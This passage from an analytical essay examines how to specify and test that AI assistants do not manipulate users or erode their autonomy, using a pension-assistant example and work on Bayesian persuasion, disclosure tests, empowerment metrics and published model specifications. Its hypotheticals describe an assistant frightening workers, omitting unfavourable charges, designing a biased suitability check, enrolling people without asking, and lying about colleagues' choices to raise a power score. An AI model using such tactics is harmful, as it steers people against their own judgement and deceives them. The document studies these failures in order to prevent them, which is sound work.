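### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome shifts in preferences from unwelcome ones. That requires knowing a person's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that kept his tastes on their natural course would serve him badly.

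People also have preferences about how they change. The worker may want to become a keener saver by learning about pensions but object to becoming one through fear, even if her contribution ends up the same. Such preferences would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if he objects to how he would change and she accepts how she would. The 2024 model cannot directly represent this difference because its reward functions do not score changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores.

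Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before showing anything that would change the user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. The recommender must predict the change to do this, so the proposal also needs a user model. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could first change the user's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) and then obtain consent honestly. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them. Consenting to each small change is also different from consenting to their combined effect.

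People will want different limits. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to decide for themselves or feared bias. Some respondents made exceptions, such as "unless expressly requested". Companies have had little reason to ask users what they want. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), recommender developers have widely stopped using stated preferences because past behaviour is a better predictor of what users will do.

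Asking for approval afterwards avoids the need for a forecast. In 2019, the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge it afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that this test fails when the nudge works by changing the standard people judge by. He proposed requiring approval both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his test from single nudges to whole policies. Bob's case would fail it, but so would Diana's, because she did not want to get off the couch.

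Kanwal and Tran also use approval after the fact, requiring that a person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, stay below a limit. On its own, this condition has the same fault as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is satisfied. Their other conditions would have to protect him. These include the limits on influence, the condition on factual errors, a limit on conflict between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term commitments and values, and a requirement to keep her future options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

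### The baseline when everyone already uses AI

All of these limits depend on what "without the system" means. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. None of these baselines is neutral. In the 2022 simulation, users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them. Ashton and Franklin accept the idea of penalizing unnatural shifts but find random recommendations a poor way to define a natural shift.

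The choice of baseline gets harder once most people use AI. If the employer withdrew the pension assistant, the worker would probably ask another chatbot. Suppose a leaflet would raise her fear by 0.05 on some scale, a rival chatbot by 0.30 and this assistant by 0.35. The assistant's influence is then 0.30 compared with the leaflet, but only 0.05 compared with the rival. If rivals are the baseline, every product in the industry could frighten its customers and still stay within a small limit, because the others do the same. But the operator is held responsible for fear the worker would have felt anyway if the leaflet is the baseline.

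An experiment can remove one person's access to a technology but not everyone else's. Kanwal and Tran cite a study that randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people then followed the news less, were less polarized and reported greater well-being. Their friends were still on Facebook, so the result is weak evidence about a world without it. For pension advice, the equivalent control group would be workers who use no AI but whose colleagues, newspapers and employer all do. Records from before AI became common describe a less affected population, but using them as a baseline requires predicting how those people's preferences would have developed since then without AI.

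A specifier could set one limit relative to the rival chatbot, to assess what this product adds, and another relative to the leaflet, to assess the total effect. This would at least stop an operator from picking the more flattering comparison, but it would not help where the natural course is harmful. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because protecting that person's agency may require changing those preferences.

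## Stating that a system must not bypass rational agency

A limit on preference change penalizes the pension assistant equally for clearly explaining compound interest and for using scare tactics, though most people would object only to the scare tactics. The explanation works through the worker's rational agency, her capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, while scare tactics may bypass it. A specifier could therefore require that the assistant not bypass her rational agency, but a verifier can't check this until someone decides what evidence would reveal a bypass. One could compare the worker's response with a perfect reasoner's, test whether it stays the same once she knows what the assistant is doing, or trace which parts of the message influenced her.

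### Comparison with an ideal Bayesian

An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. For this test, she also knows the rule σ by which the system selects its messages, where σ(x | ω) is the probability of message x when the facts are ω. If she gave ω a probability of μ₀(ω) beforehand, then after reading x she gives it

μ*(ω | x) = σ(x | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ_ω′ σ(x | ω′) μ₀(ω′)

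The specification requires the real person's belief b to stay within a tolerance δ of this:

| b(ω | x) − μ*(ω | x) | ≤ δ

Suppose half of all pension funds have a high annual charge, and the assistant mentions the charge only when it is low. A worker who sees no charge mentioned and infers nothing from the omission still puts the probability of a high charge at 0.5. The ideal Bayesian infers that an omitted charge must be high and puts the probability at 1. The gap is 0.5, so the assistant fails even though everything it wrote was true.

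An auditor can estimate σ by running the assistant on many invented worker files and counting how often each kind of message appears. A quiz can measure what workers believe after a message, but predicting what they would believe after an untested message requires a user model.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example that shows how much influence this test permits. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while a judge wants the right verdict. Both start with a 30 percent probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for instance whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law makes him report the full result. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Then

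P(points to guilt) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | points to guilt) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

At even odds the judge is indifferent, and in the model she is assumed to convict. This assumption makes little difference. If the prosecutor used a probability of 0.42 instead of 3/7, guilt would be slightly more likely than innocence, and she would still convict 59.4 percent of the time. With 3/7, she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

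| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge is right exactly as often with the prosecutor's investigation as she would be with no evidence, because the investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. But her belief matches the ideal Bayesian's, so the gap between them is zero and the prosecutor passes the test.

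The pension assistant could do the same. If the scheme suits 30 percent of workers, the operator could choose a suitability check that approves all of them and three in seven of the rest, and report every result honestly. If workers are fully rational and enrol whenever the scheme has at least an even chance of suiting them, 60 percent would enrol, and the scheme would not suit half of them.

One can defend the benchmark by saying that nobody bypassed the judge's reasoning, since the prosecutor relied on it. That seems right, but it means that a system can avoid bypassing reason and still steer people for its own benefit. A specifier who wants to exclude this needs a further condition on how much the information helps the person who receives it. Let U be her expected payoff by her own standard. The condition could be

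[U(σ) − U(no information)] / [U(full information) − U(no information)] ≥ k

The prosecutor scores (0.7 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0, so he fails for any k above zero. But someone has to choose k, and computing U for the worker requires deciding which of her changing preferences to use.

The optimal investigation also produces a recognizable pattern. When the judge acquits, she is certain of innocence, and when she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties. An auditor who found that the assistant's "unsuitable" verdicts were always right and its "suitable" verdicts were right only half the time would have good reason to ask who designed the check.

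Their analysis also suggests a test on groups. A Bayesian's beliefs after a message must average to her belief beforehand, as the judge's do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If the assistant raises workers' average confidence that the scheme suits them from 30 to 45 percent, something other than Bayesian updating may have caused the rise. But honest information would have the same effect if the scheme really suits 45 percent of workers and they had been too pessimistic.

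Some harmless messages also fail the benchmark. An ideal Bayesian never forgets anything, so a reminder of the enrolment deadline should not affect her, and an assistant that helps a forgetful worker by reminding her fails. An assistant can also pass by terrifying a worker who underestimates her risk of poverty, provided she ends up believing the correct figure. Real people misjudge probabilities even after reading an honest leaflet, so a usable version would probably require only that the gap between a worker's response and the ideal Bayesian's be no larger with the assistant than with the leaflet.

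### Whether the response survives disclosure

A disclosure test needs no ideal reasoner. The tester sends some workers the message x alone and others the same message with a note d explaining its aim and technique, and requires that

| P(enrol | x, d) − P(enrol | x) | ≤ δ

The idea is that if an influence depends on concealment, it should weaken when the concealment ends. A randomized experiment can measure both probabilities without any account of how the worker thinks. The prosecutor passes this test too, because the judge already knows what the prosecutor is doing.

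Experiments on defaults show a problem with this test. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form came with a default. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose; they told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced choices.

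Later work found similar results with other kinds of choice. In a 2018 laboratory experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, participants could give money to climate protection. Telling them about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar reported in 2016 that disclosure did little to reduce default effects among consumers, but that asking people to spell out their preferences did.

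These defaults are acceptable under the disclosure test, and one explanation for why their effect persists supports that result. People may regard the default as reasonable advice, or not care enough to change it, and knowing its purpose gives them no reason to do so. But the effect may also persist because knowing about inertia doesn't reduce it, just as two lines of equal length can still look unequal after someone has measured them. If a default works like that, the fact that its effect survives disclosure shows how little the person's reasoning affects the outcome, and the test most readily approves the influences that are hardest to resist.

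Suppose 50 percent of workers enrol when the box is blank, 80 percent with an unexplained default and 78 percent with an explained one. Disclosure changes enrolment by 2 points, so the default passes at any tolerance above that, even though enrolment with the explained default is still 28 points higher than with a blank box. A tester could learn more by explaining the default, asking workers what they want from a pension, and then having them fill in a form with the box blank. If enrolment fell to about 50 percent, most of the default's effect would have depended on workers not thinking the matter through.

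Disclosure can also make good advice fail. A worker who learns that the operator earns a fee may reject a recommendation that was right for her. The disclosure has changed her response, but it may have damaged her judgement instead of restoring it.

### Tracing the effect through reasons

The remaining approach asks what caused the change. Divide a message into its content c, the claims that bear on whether the worker should enrol, and its delivery f, which includes wording, timing and pictures. With f₀ for a plain delivery, the specification could require

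| P(enrol | c, f) − P(enrol | c, f₀) | ≤ δ

An operator can test whether delivery affects enrolment by giving two groups of workers the same facts, one in dry language and the other beside a photograph of a cold kitchen. A difference in enrolment wouldn't prove that the photograph bypassed the workers' rational agency, because it may have led them to study figures they would otherwise have skipped.

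To allow for this, the condition has to refer to causal paths. The photograph frightens the worker. Her fear may lead her to deliberate and then enrol, which the specification permits, or to enrol directly, which it forbids. Fear is then a recanting witness in Avin and colleagues' sense, so experiments alone cannot determine the effect along the forbidden path. The specifier also needs assumptions about how fear and deliberation interact, which amount to a model of the worker's reasoning.

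A less demanding variant varies the facts within each style of delivery. In a hypothetical choice, some participants see an annual charge of 0.5 percent and others a charge of 3 percent. If 70 percent of both groups enrol after a frightening message, but enrolment differs greatly between the groups after a plain one, the frightening delivery has made people less responsive to a reason that should matter. This test doesn't require a theory of deliberation, but someone still has to decide which facts should matter and by how much.

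The entries below are inferences from the three conditions, not experimental results.

| Influence | Ideal Bayesian | Disclosure | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's investigation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Charge mentioned only when low | Fails | Probably fails | Passes, because the facts she saw were real reasons |
| Reminder of a forgotten deadline | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Default with its purpose explained | Fails if the figure tells her nothing | Often passes | Fails if inertia keeps it in place |
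| Sound advice from a paid adviser | Passes | May fail | Passes |

An operator who had to satisfy all three conditions would have to give up reminders, and could still copy the prosecutor.

### Objections to the bypassing criterion

Klenk argues that bypassing rationality is the wrong criterion for manipulation, however one measures it. He takes it to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, and objects that this leaves out peer pressure and charm. For example, someone who gives in to her colleagues may have thought carefully about what she would lose by refusing.

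He also objects that the criterion condemns influences that nearly everyone considers acceptable. People often believe testimony because they trust the source, and they use heuristics such as preferring the option they recognize. Neither involves much conscious deliberation, yet a friend who gives someone directions to the station isn't manipulating them, even if they believe the directions without thinking them over.

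The best reply to the second objection is to drop the link with consciousness. Klenk himself notes that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what one wants to know. One could therefore say that an influence bypasses rational agency when it triggers a shortcut where that shortcut is no longer reliable. If well-known funds tend to be cheaper, a worker does well to choose a name she knows. But if she knows the name only because the assistant has mentioned it thirty times, recognizing it no longer helps her find a cheaper fund. The same standard allows her to rely on testimony as long as her trust matches the source's reliability. A tester can measure how often a shortcut leads to the right choice with and without the assistant, but only where people agree on what the right choice is. Klenk maintains that more elaborate readings of "bypassing" have similar problems,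 so he would probably not consider the matter settled.

This reply also covers some cases of charm, since a charming adviser may win more trust than her record deserves. It doesn't cover peer pressure, which changes the consequences of refusing but leaves the person's reasoning intact. Designers can add a separate condition for pressure, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2021 definition. Klenk objects that a remedy for one kind of manipulation may not work on another, so designers would always have to say which kind they mean. His example is disclaimers, which may expose a hidden influence without stopping it from bypassing reason. This fits the experiments on defaults. Klenk's objection is a serious problem for a philosopher seeking what all manipulation has in common, but it matters less to engineers, who routinely write specifications with several separate conditions.

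The prosecutor remains a problem for any definition based on bypassing, but Klenk's own account handles him better. It suggests comparing a system's output with what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user, and treating a difference as a sign of manipulation. A prosecutor with that aim would have ordered the fully informative investigation. An auditor could run the pension assistant twice on the same worker's file, once with its normal instructions and once with instructions to help her see the reasons on both sides. The auditor would not need to measure anything in her mind. But the outputs will also differ in harmless ways, and the quality of the second run depends on how well the assistant understands what counts as a reason.

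### Definitions that AI developers use

The working definitions that AI developers have adopted mix conditions a tester can check with conditions that require judgement. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a tester can check transcripts for pressure and some kinds of trickery, but needs one of the tests above, or something better, to apply the clause on bypassing rationality.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and describe manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. An evaluator needs evidence of intent to show that an influence was deliberate, and a comparison of how well the person reasons with and without it to show depreciation. Their experiments measure propensity and efficacy, but neither measure shows whether the model circumvented anyone's capacity to reason, which is central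 to the definition.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, comes closest to the wording of this specification. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong.

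Accuracy is the easiest part to test, since an actuary can check a claim about poverty at eighty. Relevance and what counts as a weakness are matters of judgement. The point about disclosure resembles the disclosure test, but it depends on the influencer's attitude rather than the user's response. A tester could ask Claude why it sent a message and compare the answer with its instructions and recorded reasoning. A system that did not treat guilt trips as wrong would disclose them readily, so reluctance to disclose can be a warning sign of manipulation but not a definition of it.

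OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A quiz before and after a conversation could test whether people understand more, but testing whether they are better able to choose and act for themselves requires an account of what it is to choose for oneself.

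The document also has red lines, which are unchanged according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), one of them commits the company not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The red line does not define manipulation or make clear whether "targeted or scaled" applies to it, so manipulating one worker in one conversation might not count. The new provisions on human agency are defaults, which developers or users can generally override. The pension operator might therefore be able to switch off these provisions, but not the red line.

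A passage on reflection is more specific. The model is to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. It may raise these considerations, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Someone reading a log could tell whether the assistant enrolled a worker without asking because it expected her to be grateful later, and whether it mentioned the charge before she decided. But the model is to raise such considerations "when appropriate", and the reader could not determine from a log when that is. Examples could narrow the phrase, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

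Developers can automate part of this checking. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split published specifications into statements, then used one language model to write 20 test prompts for each statement and others to judge whether the responses complied. When each company's own model judged its own responses, the compliance rate was 82 percent for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. GPT-4.1 scored relatively poorly on OpenAI's statement about avoiding political manipulation. The companies have since replaced the models tested, but the method still applies.

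The judges were good at applying a rule about the length and tone of refusals, but did badly with a statement on preventing imminent harm, which told models to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. They marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, though CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the statement's wording, which the judges followed more closely than its purpose.

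A statement about bypassing rational agency gives a judge much less wording to follow. The judge must rely on its own idea of manipulation, which a judge from the same company may share with the model it is assessing. If both classify a guilt trip as friendly encouragement, the score will be high. None of the prompts in this method comes from a real user, so even a perfect score would show only that the judge found no manipulation in the text, not how the text affects anyone's reasoning.

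## Stating that people's autonomy must be preserved

An assistant can take a decision away from a worker without interfering with her reasoning, for instance by enrolling her in a scheme without asking or by refusing to process her request to leave it. A ban on bypassing rational agency does not cover this. A specifier could add a requirement that people keep the capacity to choose and to reach their goals. Several researchers have tried to measure that capacity so that developers can train systems to preserve it.

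### Having options and having values of one's own

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Policy documents often protect one part without saying which. The European Commission's expert group on AI asks for systems free of unjustified coercion, deception and manipulation, which mostly concerns authenticity. Other guidelines ask that people keep their decision-making power, which concerns agency.

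An assistant that frightens the worker into enrolling makes her choice less authentic, even if she can still decline. It reduces her agency if it stops her from leaving the scheme, even when she knows what she wants. Losing options can also change people's values, because they adapt their preferences to what is available. For example, a worker who only ever sees three funds may stop wanting any others.

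Prunkl's test of authenticity comes from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a decision as a person's own if and only if she would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. A tester therefore has to ask workers whether they endorse their choices after thinking them over, because observing their behavior is not enough. Agency looks easier to formalize because one can count a person's options, and most of the measures below start with agency.

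### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. They treat the world as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a signal by acting and receives it later through its sensors. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a)

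A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses n steps later. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. The formula maximizes this quantity over p(a), the probability distribution over action sequences. Later work usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world.

Suppose the worker can choose any of eight contribution rates on the pension form, and her choice always takes effect. She can reach eight different outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she were enrolled at 8 percent whatever she chose, her empowerment would be 0 bits.

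The figure depends on which outcomes count as different. An operator that let workers set the rate in steps of a tenth of a percentage point could offer 80 rates and raise the figure to about 6.3 bits, though few workers would care about the extra choices. Klyubin and colleagues accept such results. In their account, the ability to produce a visible flash adds to an agent's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

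### Assistants that increase people's control

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward so that it could help her without knowing her goal. In one simulation, four heavy blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where she wanted to go. An assistant that inferred the goal always succeeded when it considered two candidates and one was right. When it treated every square as a candidate, it succeeded in only 50 percent of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 2.57 when goal inference worked perfectly.

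Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. The copilot's reward included a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's position varied over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this term in the reward and 17 percent without it. They also reported more control with the term, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions. When the researchers gave the term too much weight, the copilot prioritized stability above all else, so it overrode the player and hovered instead of landing.

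In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced capacity with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how she actually behaves, rather than the maximum over all the ways she might behave. It is easier to estimate from data. In one cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with a randomly acting one and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. They also proved that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average, assuming that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that every state is reachable.

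In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. When someone types routine code, a model can predict the text, so the person's keystrokes carry little information about the future. They trained an assistant to write this predictable code and stop where the next step became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time.

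However, a predictable choice can still matter. If nearly every worker of a certain age picks 8 percent, an assistant trained this way might fill in 8 percent for the next worker. She would lose the chance to decide, and this would count as help with routine typing under the method.

### Steering that leaves the figure at three bits

Now suppose the assistant frightens the worker into choosing 8 percent every time she opens the form. All eight buttons still work, and each still leads to its own outcome. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* explains why her empowerment doesn't change: the calculation fixes the link from actions to outcomes and lets the distribution over actions vary. It therefore includes the distribution in which she picks each rate equally often, even though the assistant has made sure she never will. Her empowerment stays at 3 bits, so the assistant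 would satisfy a specification that required at least 3 bits.

Effective empowerment does depend on how often she picks each rate. If she always picks 8 percent, it is 0 bits, because her action carries no information. If she picks 8 percent 90 percent of the time and the other seven rates equally often, it is about 0.75 bits. But she would also score 0 if she had thought carefully and settled on 8 percent. If an assistant rolled an eight-sided die each time and frightened her into picking the resulting rate, she would score the full 3 bits, although she would have decided nothing.

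### Penalizing the loss of goals

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system which does what people intend can still harm them, because it can change what they intend. They define agency as having future options that lead to well-being, and value each available goal g by a function f(g) that covers both how much it contributes to well-being and how able the person is to achieve it. An action's effect on agency is

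K′ = Σᵢ Uᵢ · f(gᵢ after the action)

Uᵢ is 1 if the goal keeps or gains value, and a penalty factor if it loses value. Mitelut and colleagues add this factor so that a large gain on one goal cannot justify the complete loss of another. A system should then maximize its user's expected approval plus K′, summed over everyone its action affects.

As written, the formula fails in the case it was meant to handle. If two goals are worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys the other, the destroyed goal is worth 0, and 0 times any penalty factor is still 0. K′ is therefore 12, which is more than the 10 from doing nothing. Subtracting the loss would fix this, since 12 − 5 = 7 is less than 10. The definition also requires someone to decide which goals promote well-being, and Mitelut and colleagues do not trust people to judge that perfectly for themselves.

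In their simulations, a person repeatedly chose among four options with the same average reward. When the person's valuations of the options drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it expected to be most valuable and slightly raised the person's valuation of it. The nudge was 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet the person ended up choosing one option almost exclusively, because nudges in one direction accumulate while random changes largely cancel out. Freezing the system's information about the person's values at the start reduced the effect but did not prevent it.

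The person could still pick any of the four options at every step, so her empowerment in the 2005 sense never fell below log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although Mitelut and colleagues describe the result as a loss of options. The system changed how much she valued them, which in Prunkl's terms concerns authenticity. The remedy that worked was a hard limit on how far the system could shift the value of an option, which is a limit on preference change. As in the recommender simulations, the researchers wrote the influence into the model, so its strength in real people remains unknown.

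### Power as the number of goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that she attains it if she has that goal, with a discount for delay. Her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable outcomes. They suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, as before. Someone who gets one of the eight by lottery, whatever she does, has −3 bits.

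It is possible to detect some manipulation without knowing what a person wants, but the system needs a model of how she would behave given each goal, including her mistakes. The table applies the three measures to the eight contribution rates, without the discount for delay.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants each rate equally often and gets it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
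| She has settled on 8 percent by herself | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The assistant makes her want 8 percent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The assistant misleads her into picking 8 percent, whatever she wants | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The form accepts only 8 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goal-based power falls when the assistant misleads the worker about how to get what she wants, provided the user model predicts that she will be deceived. It stays at 3 bits when the assistant changes what she wants, because the calculation takes each goal as given. None of the three measures distinguishes a worker who chose 8 percent herself from one who wants it because the assistant changed her goal.

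The objective then combines power across people, time and uncertain futures, giving extra weight to people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham prove that a system pursuing it would limit the length of menus, since people make more mistakes with long ones. In their model the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. A worker choosing among 19 funds would get the one she wanted only 53 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for eight funds. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 2.1, though many workers would probably prefer the shorter one.

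### How a power objective can lead to manipulation

Heitzig and Potham argue informally, without a proof or an experiment, that their objective could lead to strategic manipulation of people's beliefs. False beliefs usually make goals harder to attain, so the objective usually discourages lying. The exceptions are situations where people all end up with fewer options if they correctly predict one another's behaviour.

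For example, an employer might offer to open a cheaper fund if half the staff apply. Each worker rightly expects her colleagues not to apply, so nobody does, and she can reach only two outcomes, the ordinary fund or no pension. The assistant then falsely tells everyone that most of their colleagues have already applied. If enough workers believe this and apply, the cheaper fund opens. Each worker can now reach three outcomes, and her power rises from 1 bit to about 1.6. The lie raises the score because the objective rewards attaining goals and gives no separate credit for true beliefs.

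Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system for the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what its own model predicts. A developer would have to estimate those beliefs, and the penalty would not cover false beliefs about other things, such as the annual charge. They are also unsure whether the manipulation is undesirable, since it would occur only where it increased people's power overall. If workers are entitled to the truth even in those cases, the system needs a separate rule against deceiving them.

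### Combining the requirement with a ban on manipulation

A power requirement is most useful against systems that take control away openly. An assistant that enrolls the worker and tells her it did so for her own good has hidden nothing and exploited no weakness, but it has made her choice irrelevant. An engineer can also check part of the requirement without a user model, by confirming that the form still offers every contribution rate and a way to leave.

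A requirement to preserve autonomy can also protect people who never talk to the system. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one simulated person's effective empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. Similarly, a scheduling assistant might keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. A ban on manipulation would not apply, since the assistant never communicates with the colleagues who lose the rooms.

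However, this requirement is a poor substitute for a ban on manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, defines it by outcomes, including whether people act in line with their own values. It notes that people can be disempowered without losing any capacity. The frightened worker is an example, since all eight buttons still work.

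The main drawback arises when people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to far fewer places on holiday after having a child. They do not want assistants to discourage people from having children. Joining a pension scheme is similar, because the worker gives up the use of her money until she retires. Suppose she could spend it in eight ways next year, but in only one way if she enrols. Enrolling reduces her options by 3 bits when measured a year ahead, but may increase them by several bits when measured at retirement. The choice of time horizon could therefore decide whether the assistant encourages her to enrol, although the decision should be hers.

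Heitzig and Potham's system would handle this better than one that only preserves options. It might ask her to confirm an irreversible choice, but it would eventually obey, because a person whose orders are never carried out cannot achieve her goals. In their example, with a 10 percent chance of error at each step, it asks for confirmation once. That seems reasonable for a pension decision, though it would be irritating for small ones.

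A simpler solution is to count only the options that the assistant removes and ignore those the worker gives up herself. But the operator then has a reason to get her to give them up, and if she locks away her savings out of fear, the specification would still count that as her own choice. Ignoring such choices is safe only if the assistant did not manipulate her into them, so a specifier who wants to respect people's freedom to commit themselves still has to define manipulation.

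## Deciding what can be proved about the system alone

Most of the conditions so far refer to the worker's beliefs, fears or aims, which a verifier cannot find in the pension assistant's code. The others may be provable without a user model. A specifier can look for them by checking whether each condition applies to a single run of the system, a comparison of several runs, or the system together with a person.

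### Conditions on one run, on several runs, and on a person

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system by the set T of all its possible runs, or traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). For example, they give the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. "Never ask again after a refusal" has the same form, and an auditor can tell from one transcript whether that conversation broke the rule.

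A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies it if T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference with response times. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under a second is a trace property, while requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. A limit on how often the assistant uses guilt trips is also a hyperproperty, since one guilt trip does not violate it.

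Most conditions on the system and a person together are counterfactual. They compare what happens to the worker with what would have happened after another message, or without the assistant. With a model of the user, a specifier can include the worker's state of mind in each run, and the comparison becomes a hyperproperty of the assistant and the user model combined. The logic is no harder than before, but the runs now depend on the user model's assumptions about psychology.

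The table applies this to the specifications discussed so far. The classification is an inference from their definitions.

| Specification | Condition on | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Show the annual charge beside the matching payment; accept a first refusal | One run | The software |
| Offer every contribution rate and a way to leave | One run | The software |
| Limit how often the assistant uses manipulative techniques | Several runs | The software, typical inputs and an agreed list of techniques |
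| Keep empowerment at 3 bits or more | Several runs | The software, and a decision on which outcomes count as different |
| Send what an assistant aiming to reveal reasons would send | Several runs, from two versions of the system | Both versions and a standard for reasons |
| No control incentive on the worker's fear | System and person | The training code, if her fear cannot affect the score; otherwise a user model |
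| Path-specific objective | System and person | The training code, to show that the incentive is gone; a user model, to compute the score correctly |
| No hidden influence; no faulty beliefs or emotions | System and person | Workers' answers or a user model, and a standard for beliefs and emotions |
| Limited preference change; unambiguous desirability | System and person | A user model and a baseline |
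| Ideal Bayesian, disclosure and reasons tests | System and person | Experiments for the messages tried; a user model for the rest |
| Effective empowerment; goal-based power | System and person | A model of how she acts |

Empowerment needs no model of how the worker acts, which is also why it stayed at 3 bits when the assistant frightened her.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

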